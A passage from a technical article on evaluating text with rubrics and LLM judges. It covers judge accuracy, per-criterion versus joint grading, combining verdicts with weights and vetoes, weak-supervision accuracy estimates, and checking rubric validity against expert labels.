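| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.0% |
| o3 | | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, was barely better than guessing on the HARD set. How Pan and colleagues built the set affects some of the other scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models whose disagreement put items in the set, so every item in it is one that at least one of the four got wrong. In contrast, o3 helped set the labels it was then tested on. Two people who checked 160 items from across the benchmark agreed with 85.0% of the labels, so the benchmark can't reliably rank judges that score above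 about 85%. Even the EASY scores probably understate how well judges do on an ordinary rubric, because the benchmark leaves out criteria that were easy for all four models from the start.

Some objective criteria in this benchmark were harder to judge than style and tone. Pan and colleagues found that four judges were 79% to 87% accurate on style and tone, compared with 67% to 88% on form, which includes quantities, layout and order. GPT-4o was right about the order of elements only 61.3% of the time. RE-AD used code for formatting, whereas these judges had to count and compare for themselves, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. All four judges also had difficulty deciding whether a response kept to an assigned persona (71% to 82%), and code can't help with that.

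Rao and Callison-Burch found a difference closer to RE-AD's when two models graded research reports. The models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. In their chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so it is again better to check length with a program.

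### One criterion at a time or all together

An LLM judge can receive the whole rubric in one call or a single criterion per call. The main argument for separate calls is that an error on one criterion doesn't spread to the others. For example, a favourable verdict on a summary's style can't influence the verdict on its accuracy if the judge assesses accuracy in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls the default in their software for this reason, although their experiments don't compare the two methods.

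Pan and colleagues did compare them, with and without asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict. The figures are again balanced accuracy, on a sample from both sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria together, reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One at a time, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One at a time, reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

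Different judges also gave more similar scores when they graded each criterion in a separate call, with reasoning. When three judges graded one model's responses using the whole list at once and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave them 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Since both the calls and the reasoning changed, separate calls may account for only part of the improvement.

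The comparison in the table is biased towards separate calls. EASY labels are the unanimous verdicts of four models, including GPT-4.1, that judged one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on EASY items judged separately, it was largely repeating its own earlier verdicts. On HARD items, with reasoning, the advantage of separate calls shrinks to 5.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. For hard criteria based on system prompts (the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role and rules), both models did better with the whole list. Separate judging probably helps, but by less than the 7 to 12 points in the main result.

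RE-AD provides evidence on the other side. Malreddy and colleagues also gave all 20 rules to one model in a single call:

| Method | Formatting F1 | Simple F1 | Subjective F1 | Total F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, code for formatting | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.551 | 0.749 | 2.3 s |
| All rules together, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.471 | 0.890 | 0.590 | 0.628 | 5.8 s |
| All rules together, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.612 | 0.742 | 36.9 s |

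The separate method had the best total only because code checked the formatting. On the rules judged by a language model, the single call did better in both tiers. Even the small model given all the rules at once beat the large model given one subjective rule at a time. Malreddy and colleagues suggest that rules depend on one another and that splitting them removes context needed for subjective judgements. For example, a grader who knows that the guidelines require an Indian setting might be less likely to flag a local form of address as slang. Checking formatting with code and everything else in a single call would probably have produced the best total, but at up to 37 seconds it would be too slow for annotators waiting for feedback.

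Dev and colleagues draw a more general conclusion against splitting. They compared five ways of using a model to score text:

- *Single rubric*: the model receives the whole rubric and gives one score.
- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *List of items*: the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each listed item in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model breaks a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program fits their weights.
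- *Prompt optimisation*: software adjusts the instructions automatically to reduce errors on artificial examples.

Error here is the average distance between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. The main result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker baseline models, not to the other methods. The single rubric also had lower error than decomposition when the two were compared directly. On school essays, the error for GPT-4.1 was 13.4% with the single rubric and 13.6% with decomposition, and for GPT-4o it was 11.9% and 15.5%. On a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, decomposition roughly doubled the error for most models.

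### Why the results differ

The studies used different reference labels. The experts who scored the essays gave each an overall score from 1 to 6. A model with the single rubric does the same task, while a model that uses decomposition has to derive the overall score from judgements on separate criteria. Pan and colleagues instead tested whether a judge was right about each criterion. A method can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, especially since wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total score.

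Besides changing the number of calls, decomposition at RAND used criteria written by a model and weights that a program fitted to artificial essays. If the criteria or weights were poor, the scores would be poor even if every verdict were correct. The list-of-items method is a better test of separate judging because the items come from the experts' own rubric. Dev and colleagues tried it on the biology answers, which had between 1 and 22 items each, and on logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The table gives the error as a percentage of the scale.

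| Model | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, one item at a time | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues think small models have difficulty tracking many criteria in one prompt. On the DNA orders, separate calls gave worse results for every model, perhaps because the success of one step in an order depends on the steps before it. The confidence intervals overlap in every row, so these patterns are only suggestive.

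In the RubricEval comparison, GPT-4.1 gained more from separate calls than Qwen2.5-32B, although it should have gained less if model size were the only factor. The reason may be that GPT-4.1 helped set the EASY labels, since it gained slightly less than Qwen2.5-32B on HARD items. The evidence so far supports separate calls for long lists of factual criteria, especially with a small judge, and a joint call for criteria that depend on one another or on the text as a whole. None of these studies tested the newest models, which may cope better with long lists.

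### A routing rule

An author can assign each criterion by going down this list and stopping at the first description that fits:

1. The criterion passes the earlier test of whether two programmers would write programs that agree. Use code.
2. The verdict depends on specialist knowledge. Have an expert write that knowledge into the criterion and continue down the list. If that isn't possible, have the expert give the verdict.
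3. A careful reader could settle the criterion by pointing to a passage. Use an LLM judge, with one criterion per call and a reason before each verdict.
4. The verdict depends on the whole text or on other criteria, as with tone or persona. Give the judge the related criteria together, and treat its verdicts as suggestions until a test shows that they are reliable.

The test should compare the judge with an expert on items the judge has not seen as examples. It needs enough failing items to measure recall, and the Airbnb comparison shows that 12 are too few. If failures are rare, the author can plant some, as Malreddy and colleagues did, but should have a person confirm them. The choice of judge deserves more attention than elaborate prompting. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, which mostly used graded scales, exact agreement with the reference labels ranged from 19.4% for LLaMA 3.1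 8B to 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Changes to the setup usually changed agreement by a few points.

A second judge from a different model family can show which verdicts a person should check, but a majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements. Pan and colleagues compared four models' verdicts on 506 cases that two people had labelled. When all four models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single model. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that a majority vote across three model families was less accurate than Gemini alone.

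A verdict should go to a person if the judges disagree, if a judge answers that it can't assess the criterion, or if changing that verdict alone would change the label. If a criterion has low precision, a person should also confirm any failure that has serious consequences, such as rejecting an annotator's work. The number of verdicts a person has to check depends on the rubric. The two models that graded research reports disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts, so a person would have had to check about 600 out of 2,793. A small random sample of the unanimous verdicts is worth checking too, because judges can make the same mistake. If two people disagree about a verdict, the author should rewrite the criterion before grading anything else with it.

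## Combining verdicts into one label

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The rubric for the answer has ten criteria. The answer meets nine minor ones, such as giving the usual dose, suggesting food with the tablets and using plain language. It misses the tenth, which requires a warning that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Even if every verdict is right, the label depends on the aggregation rule:

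| Rule | Label | What can make up for a missed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria met | FAIL | Nothing |
| At least eight met | PASS | Any other criterion |
| Weighted sum of at least 0.8, with the warning worth three minor criteria | FAIL (0.75) | Other criteria, at a fixed rate |
| At least eight met, with a veto if the warning is missing | FAIL | Nothing for the warning, any other criterion for the rest |

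"All met" suits a rubric in which every criterion is essential. A count suits criteria that are roughly interchangeable, as the eight key points in the summary task might be. A veto suits a rubric in which most criteria are interchangeable but one or two are essential.

With the weighted sum, the answer fails only because of the pass mark. The warning has 3/12 of the total weight, so an answer without it can score up to 0.75 and would pass if the pass mark were lowered to 0.7. The extra weight also means that an answer that gives the warning but misses three minor criteria scores 0.75 too. An explicit veto avoids both problems.

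Giving one criterion slightly more weight has little effect on the score of an answer that fails it. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 2 on seven modules and gives medical safety 1.25 times the weight of most others. An answer with zero for safety and full marks everywhere else would still score 1.67 out of 2. The rubric records critical failures separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

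Other rubrics subtract points for faults. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an answer earns 50 of 60 possible units and then loses 30, which reduces its score from 83.3 to 33.3. But because the penalty is still part of a sum, enough credit elsewhere can offset it.

A veto lets a single verdict decide the label, so it is worth checking that verdict again. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a zero on any of several broad criteria rejects the whole response. Reviewers check the zeros first because a grader sometimes gives a 0, which is for fabricated data, when the grader's comment describes a 1, which is for several factual errors.

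Some criteria make sense only if another is met. An answer that recommends the wrong drug should get no credit for "gives the correct dose". Chen and colleagues warn that a flat weighted sum gives false credit in such cases. It can also penalize one mistake several times. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes early errors that cause an agent to fail every later criterion, and marks some criteria as conditional. For example, a task might be to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The criterion for the case that didn't arise is left out of the score.

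### Trade-offs that the rubric leaves open

A rubric may list criteria without any rule for combining them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" The first meets two criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second meets the other two by picking a single option and using at most 12 words. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins by the same margin.

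In one experiment, six open-weight models received the exact verdicts for pairs of responses, with instructions to name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. With reasoning switched off, the models got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each response was better on at least one criterion. Whenever a model chose the same response in both display orders, it chose the one that met more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting. Models that reasoned first made 2 such mistakes in 9,720 judgements. A short program makes none, so an LLM judge should supply the verdicts and code should combine them.

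An author who can't settle on exact weights can state a range. Pan and colleagues name a winner only if it wins under every weighting in the range, and a similar check works for a pass mark. If the bleeding warning could reasonably count for anything from two to five minor criteria, the warfarin answer scores between 9/11 (0.82) and 9/14 (0.64). With a pass mark of 0.8, the answer could pass or fail, so the rubric doesn't yet determine the label.

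### Where weights come from

The simplest way to weight criteria is to ask experts. Wang and colleagues had annotators weight each criterion in their test of web-research agents, then divided the weight of the criteria a report met by the total weight of all the criteria. This assumes that experts can express importance as a number. The Pyramid method instead weights each point by how often it appears in reference texts, which assumes that writers include what matters.

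A program can instead fit the weights to human labels. Given items that have a verdict on each criterion and an overall label from a person, it finds the weights that best reproduce the overall labels. This assumes that those labels are the intended ones and that the sample contains enough failures of each kind. If only two of 500 answers omit the bleeding warning, the data contain almost no information about how much weight that omission should get.

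Fitted weights may also depend on who gave the verdicts. Pan and colleagues applied their no-trade-off rule to 2,707 comparisons for which people had scored each criterion and stated an overall preference. The rule contradicted a person's preference in 0.6% of cases when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other people's scores.

A language model can set weights too, though asking for them directly works poorly. *Not All Criteria Matter* has the model compare two criteria at a time, in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, the ratio of its weight to the other's is set to a fixed number, such as 3. Otherwise the ratio is 1. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which matches every ratio exactly if the comparisons are consistent. With a ratio of 3, if the model picked the bleeding warning over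 each of the nine minor criteria and tied those with each other, the warning would get 0.25 and the others 1/12 each.

On six benchmarks, scoring with these weights matched people's preferences 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. When the model assigned the weights directly, accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.8 points. The researchers tuned the multiple for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate their method's results.

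Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found less to gain from changing how verdicts are combined while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Arranging the criteria in a hierarchy or reducing the weight of correlated ones changed accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 points, compared with weighting the criteria by importance scores from 1 to 5. Because that baseline already had weights, the result isn't evidence that equal weights do as well. In the health check-up study, though, equal weights barely changed the average gap between two systems (0.109 instead of 0.103).

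Weights affect a label only when an item meets some criteria and misses others, so changing them may hardly affect the average over many items even if it changes the warfarin answer from PASS to FAIL. An author who needs correct labels for individual items should test the weights on items like that one, where the criteria conflict.

A criterion's importance is also different from how reliably the judge grades it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) correctly objects that under equal weights, a doubtful verdict counts as much as a confident one. But reducing the weight of the bleeding warning because the judge often misreads it would change what the label means. It would be safer to use a better grader for that criterion.

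### How wrong verdicts affect the label

Suppose each of ten verdicts is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. An item that meets all ten criteria passes an "all met" rule only if every verdict is right, which has a probability of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. It passes an "at least eight" rule if there are no more than two mistakes:

$$0.95^{10} + 10(0.95)^9(0.05) + 45(0.95)^8(0.05)^2 \approx 0.99$$

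An item that truly meets seven of the ten criteria passes the second rule if the grader wrongly accepts more criteria than it wrongly rejects, which happens about 10% of the time. The table gives the chance of a pass for several items, with the bleeding warning as the veto.

| Item | All met | At least eight | At least eight, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten | 60% | 99% | 94% |
| Meets nine, misses the warning | 3% | 93% | 5% |
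| Meets eight, including the warning | 0.2% | 69% | 69% |
| Meets seven, including the warning | Under 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The "all met" rule fails four in ten perfect items, and each verdict would have to be right 99.5% of the time to reduce that to one in twenty. The count rule makes most of its mistakes on items near the threshold. The veto rejects the warfarin answer 95% of the time, but it also fails a few more perfect answers.

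These figures change if errors are correlated. Suppose the grader misreads one item in twenty and gets all ten verdicts on that item wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Each verdict is still right 95% of the time, but a perfect item now passes either rule 95% of the time. "All met" is more accurate than it was with independent errors, and the count is less accurate because a misread item has no correct verdicts to offset the wrong ones.

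A *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression affects every verdict, is more harmful. If it makes the grader mark every criterion as met for one item in twenty, an item that meets seven criteria passes "all met" 5% of the time. With independent errors, it would pass less than 0.01% of the time. This is one reason for the separate calls described earlier, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no good evidence that language models show more halo than trained human essay markers, but treats the question as unresolved because the results depend heavily on how researchers calibrate the measure.

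The assumption of 95% is realistic for some judges. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts on the same criterion agreed 94.6% to 95.2% of the time, although repeated verdicts can agree and still be wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured accuracy directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu built the answers from the checklist points and similar-sounding distractors, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. With pass marks from four to seven, 90% to 96% of its labels were right.

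Almost all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. At those rates, even with independent errors, a perfect item would pass "all met" 99% of the time instead of 60%. But items just short of a threshold would often pass too, as with the lenient judge of key points described earlier. An author therefore needs to know the two error rates separately. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few criteria might remove many of them.

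### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An author can also collect several verdicts on the same question. To decide whether a summary says that profits fell, one program might search for "profits fell", another might look for a falling figure near the word "profit", and an LLM judge might read the text. A majority vote gives all three equal weight, even if one is much better than the others.

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, showed how to estimate the accuracy of such sources without any trusted labels. They call each source a *labelling function*. It votes 1 or −1, or abstains with 0. In their simplest model, function $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$, and its vote is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The two labels are equally common, and the functions make their mistakes independently. The probability of a set of votes $\Lambda$ together with a true label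 $Y$ is then

$$\mu(\Lambda, Y) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\begin{cases}\beta_i\alpha_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = Y\\ \beta_i(1-\alpha_i) & \text{if } \Lambda_i = -Y\\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = 0\end{cases}$$

$Y$ is unknown, so the method adds the probabilities for both possible values of $Y$ and searches for the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s that make the observed votes most likely.

Three functions that never abstain show why this can work. Let $a_i = 2\alpha_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If errors are independent, the rate at which two functions agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals $a_i a_j$. Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

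$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

Function 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreements, so the author has to assume that the functions are usually right. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method, FlyingSquid, that works from triplets and needs no search.

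The more accurate functions then get more influence. A vote from function $i$ has weight $\log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$, which is 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 here. If the best function disagrees with the other two, the two possible labels are almost equally likely. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gives a version with separate weights for "met" and "not met" votes. For a judge as lenient as Zhu's, "met" would multiply the odds that a point is present by about 10, while "not met" would divide them by several hundred.

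Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks of extracting relations from text, such as which mutations cause which traits, using 7 to 146 functions per task. The earlier systems ran the functions in a fixed order and kept the first vote. Data programming raised the F1 of final models that used hand-tuned features by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

### Shared errors

Suppose that functions 2 and 3 are copies of the same keyword search, each right 70% of the time, and function 1 is still right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so their product is 1, while the product of either copy with function 1 averages 0.32. Because the calculation treats the copies' agreement as evidence of accuracy, it puts their accuracy at 100% and that of function 1, the best of the three, at 66%.

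Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two functions are similar or that one corrects another, and their model takes these links into account. This raised F1 by 2.3 points on a disease-tagging task. People find such links hard to specify, so later researchers developed ways to learn them from the functions' votes or code, as Zhang and colleagues report.

Using different language models doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391, so the number of independent votes to which the $k = 9$ judges were equivalent was

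$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Estimating each judge's accuracy and weighting its votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, even when the method could use the correct answers. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

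Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items they disagreed on, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder version of the problem on other tasks, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

### SALUS

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, try to get independent verdicts by using different kinds of evidence. They look for mistakes in benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. Each question comes with a reference query, which SALUS labels correct or erroneous. Four language models write their own queries, and 44 labelling functions then vote on the reference query. Some functions compare the results of running the queries, some compare the queries' structure, and others check the query against the wording of the question,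 for example whether "how many" leads to a count.

Votes from functions of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.567, while votes from functions of different kinds had a correlation of 0.081. The low figure is encouraging but doesn't establish independence, because it measures correlation between votes and the model's assumption is about errors. Two poor functions can also have nearly uncorrelated votes.

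On 298 queries that people had checked, SALUS had an F1 of 0.919 for finding errors, compared with 0.890 for both a majority vote of the four models and data programming alone. The improvement came from a further stage, which uses data programming's most confident labels to learn which model to trust on each kind of query. SALUS did worst where the four models missed the same errors, and found only four of the seven errors caused by inconsistent data.

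### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes an author needs only the share of items that deserve to pass. Let $q$ be the grader's pass rate, $s$ the share of truly passing items that it passes, and $f$ the share of truly failing items that it passes. If $p$ is the true pass rate, then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The author estimates $s$ and $f$ from a small random sample with trusted labels. Zhou and colleagues did this for 1,534 reference queries in the BIRD benchmark. SALUS passed 57.2% of them. Zhou and colleagues had checked 200 of the queries by hand. The published rates imply that, of those 200, SALUS passed 117 of the 132 correct queries ($s = 0.886$) and 6 of the 68 erroneous ones ($f = 0.088$). The corrected pass rate is $(0.572 - 0.088)/(0.886 - 0.088)$, or about 61%.

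The 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 67%. The hand-checked sample alone gives 66%, with an interval of about 59% to 73%, so running SALUS on the other 1,334 queries made the estimate only slightly more precise. A better grader would help more. If $s$ and $f$ are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero, which turns small errors in the sample into large errors in the estimate. The correction also leaves the individual labels unchanged, so someone who wants to remove the erroneous queries still has to find them.

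## Testing whether the rubric captures the intended label

Two graders label 200 summaries using the summary task's rule, which requires at least six of eight key points. They agree on 190 and settle the other ten by discussion. Experts who haven't seen the key points then read the same summaries and decide which would leave a reader correctly informed.

| | Experts: PASS | Experts: FAIL |
|---|---|---|
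| Rubric: PASS | 80 | 40 (false passes) |
| Rubric: FAIL | 10 (false fails) | 70 |

The graders agreed with each other on 95% of the summaries, but their labels match the experts' on only 150 of the 200 (75%). 60% of the summaries pass under the rubric and the experts pass 45%, so chance agreement is $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.49$, and kappa is $0.26/0.51 \approx 0.51$. The rubric is therefore reliable but only moderately valid. More careful grading wouldn't help much, because even if all ten disputed summaries were among the 50 errors, the graders would have independently given the same wrong label to each of the other 40.

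The rubric passes 89% of the summaries that deserve to pass (80 of 90) but fails only 64% of those that deserve to fail (70 of 110). Because most of its errors are too lenient, its main fault is more likely to be a missing requirement than a mistaken one. To find out, the rubric's author has to read the 50 errors and ask the experts for their reasons.

### Missing criteria

Suppose 22 of the 40 false passes state enough key points but also contain a false statement, such as a lawsuit that never happened. No criterion covers false statements, so the graders were right to ignore them. When experts reject several items for the same reason and no criterion covers it, the rubric is missing a criterion.

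The author adds "contains no false statements". The graders now catch all 22 but wrongly fail 4 of the 80 good summaries. That leaves 18 false passes and 14 false fails, so agreement with the experts rises to 84% and kappa to 0.68. These figures overstate how well the new rubric works, because the author got the idea for the criterion from the same summaries. The author needs to test it on new summaries.

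Rubric writers tend to test for the faults they have thought of. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the faults that rubric writers had not thought of. They invented cloud computing systems for 12 companies, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security weaknesses, and collected correct and flawed reports on each system. They then made a second version of each inventory, which the rubric writers never saw, and added one more real weakness to it. A report that was correct for the first version omitted this weakness, so it should fail when judged against the second.

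A hand-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports and caught every flaw of the kinds its author had planned for, but it caught none of the 12 unforeseen omissions. Another rubric caught all 12 with an open criterion requiring the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. An open criterion takes more work to check than a listed point because the grader has to go through the whole inventory.

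### Unnecessary criteria

In the same study, unnecessary criteria badly distorted the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 92 yes-or-no checks for the 12 systems from the inventories alone, and a report had to meet every check for its system. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, this rubric caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 2 of the 36 correct ones. One correct report, which described a storage container of payroll files that anyone could read, failed because it didn't mention logging on a second account, discuss resource locks or recommend turning off anonymous access. The task was to report weaknesses, and it required none of these.

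Asgari and colleagues then showed Opus a set of 36 reports, each with a pass or fail label but no reason for it, the judge's verdicts, and a flag where the label and the judge disagreed. After one revision, which made advice on fixing the weaknesses optional, the rubric passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and still caught every flawed report it had caught before. Those figures include the reports that Opus had learned from. For the eight systems that had supplied no labels, the rubric passed 75% of correct reports. After three rounds of review without labels, it still passed only 2 of the 36.

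Changing the judge made little difference. In an earlier comparison, three Claude models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports when they used hand-written checks and 0% to 4% when they used generated ones. An author whose rubric seems too strict should therefore look at the criteria before replacing the judge, although judges from other companies might differ more.

The problem also appeared on RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to their sources. Ten general checks passed 41% of the faithful responses, while a judge without a checklist passed 81%. One check, against inferences and generalisations beyond what the source directly supports, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Combining several passages into an answer usually requires light inference, which the annotators had accepted.

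Programs can impose unnecessary criteria too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each with tests to check whether a model has solved it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description. The share is probably lower in the rest of the set, since the audit covered only problems with many failures, but those 82 alone are 16% of the benchmark.

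An unnecessary criterion makes good items fail, and these false fails are all on that criterion. If nearly every item fails it, good or bad, the rubric's author can spot the problem before anyone has labelled the items. But the criterion may just be hard, so it is worth reading a few of the failures before deleting it.

### Proxies that come apart from their target

A proxy may look accurate on ordinary items because it and its target usually occur together. *Halal-NeSyNet* (Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya, 2026) gives an example from food labelling. Manufacturers can make the emulsifier E471 from plant or animal fat. Under the study's rules, a product containing it is doubtful unless the same clause of the ingredient list gives an acceptable origin or the product carries a tag such as "vegan". A proxy that checks for "plant-based" anywhere in the list would wrongly pass "bakery shortening (certified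 plant-based palm oil), emulsifier: E471", because "plant-based" describes the shortening and the origin of the emulsifier remains unknown.

Simple word-frequency classifiers labeled 86% to 87% of the main test items correctly. Fauzan and colleagues also built 180 sets of three ingredient lists that differed only in the origin of one additive, which made the correct label halal, non-halal or doubtful. Some lists also mentioned a misleading origin in another clause. The same classifiers were consistent on only 6% to 26% of these sets.

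The equivalent test for the summary task would use pairs of summaries that state the same six key points, one in a clear paragraph and the other in disconnected sentences. If experts pass the first and fail the second, but both pass the rubric, then a summary can cover the key points without being good. Such cases may be rare at first and become common once a model trains on the rubric's labels.

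### Good parts and a poor whole

Sometimes the experts reject a summary even though they accept every verdict on it and can't name a further condition that would have excluded it. Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, discussed this problem in essay marking in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). A marker may find that an essay does well on each criterion but is mediocre as a whole, or that an excellent essay looks unremarkable criterion by criterion. Markers also notice qualities that matter in a particular essay but aren't on the list. Sadler concluded that combining preset criteria can distort grades, and he preferred markers to judge the whole work and use criteria to explain that judgement.

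Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Arguments against the Use of Rubrics*, reply that many objections to rubrics rest on anecdotes or personal experience. Explicit criteria are also useful in practice because, as argued earlier, they let people see where they disagree. If an overall judgement conflicts with the criteria, the conflict may reveal a missing criterion that the rubric's author can add. Sadler's objection is strongest where such conflicts keep occurring and adding criteria never resolves them.

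Asgari and colleagues found some support for judging a response as a whole. On RAGTruth, the judge passed 75% of the faithful responses when it read the ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, compared with 41% when a response had to meet each check. They think a judge reading the whole doesn't fail an otherwise faithful answer over one borderline inference. On the security reports, however, the judge passed 4% of correct reports with either the checklist or the paragraph version of the generated checks. Reading the criteria together didn't help there because they required the wrong content.

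A rubric's author can keep the checkable criteria and ask experts for a separate overall verdict on a sample of summaries. If the experts keep rejecting summaries that meet the criteria, but for unrelated reasons, the author should tell users that PASS means only that a summary states six of the eight points.

### Terms that don't settle a new case

Under the earlier ruling on profits, "down 33%" meets the point but "weaker profits" doesn't. A new summary says profits went from £90 million to £60 million. A reader can work out that this is a fall of a third, but the summary doesn't say so. One grader marks the point as met, the other as not met, and both can defend their verdicts from the wording. An unsettled term usually shows up as a disagreement like this between careful graders. It won't show up if both happen to make the same assumption, so the author should also ask them which verdicts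 they had to guess. The author then writes a ruling and rechecks the earlier items it affects.

This differs from a case in which the rule is clear but the facts are missing. In the halal study, "doubtful" means that the ingredient list doesn't establish an additive's origin, so someone has to check the documents before the product enters a certified warehouse. Using the same label when graders find the *rule* unclear would hide a fault in the rubric.

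### Comparing the rubric with trusted labels

All these signs require labels that the author trusts more than the rubric's. The experts should label the items before they see the rubric's verdicts, because they can easily approve a label that looks defensible. A second expert should label some of the same items. If two experts agree on only 80% of the summaries, a rubric that agrees with one of them on 75% does nearly as well as another expert.

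The comparison should include both good and bad items and report accuracy separately for each, because overall accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common, as with the lazy grader described earlier. The generated security checks would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the items are flawed, but only 52% accurate on a balanced set, about the same as guessing. People who test a grader by planting faults often end up with mostly bad items, and a rubric that fails nearly everything will look good on such a set.

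When an item misses several criteria, it isn't obvious which of them deserves the credit or the blame for the label. Asgari and colleagues divide it using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that shares out a joint result by averaging over every order in which the participants could have joined. With an "all met" rule, the calculation is simple. If an item misses $k$ criteria, each of them receives $1/k$, because the first of the $k$ to join the rubric causes the failure and each is equally likely to be first. Suppose a rubric for summaries has four criteria:

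| Summary | Experts' label | Criteria not met | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FAIL | No false statements | 1 |
| 2 | FAIL | States the fall in profits; gives the cause | 1/2 |
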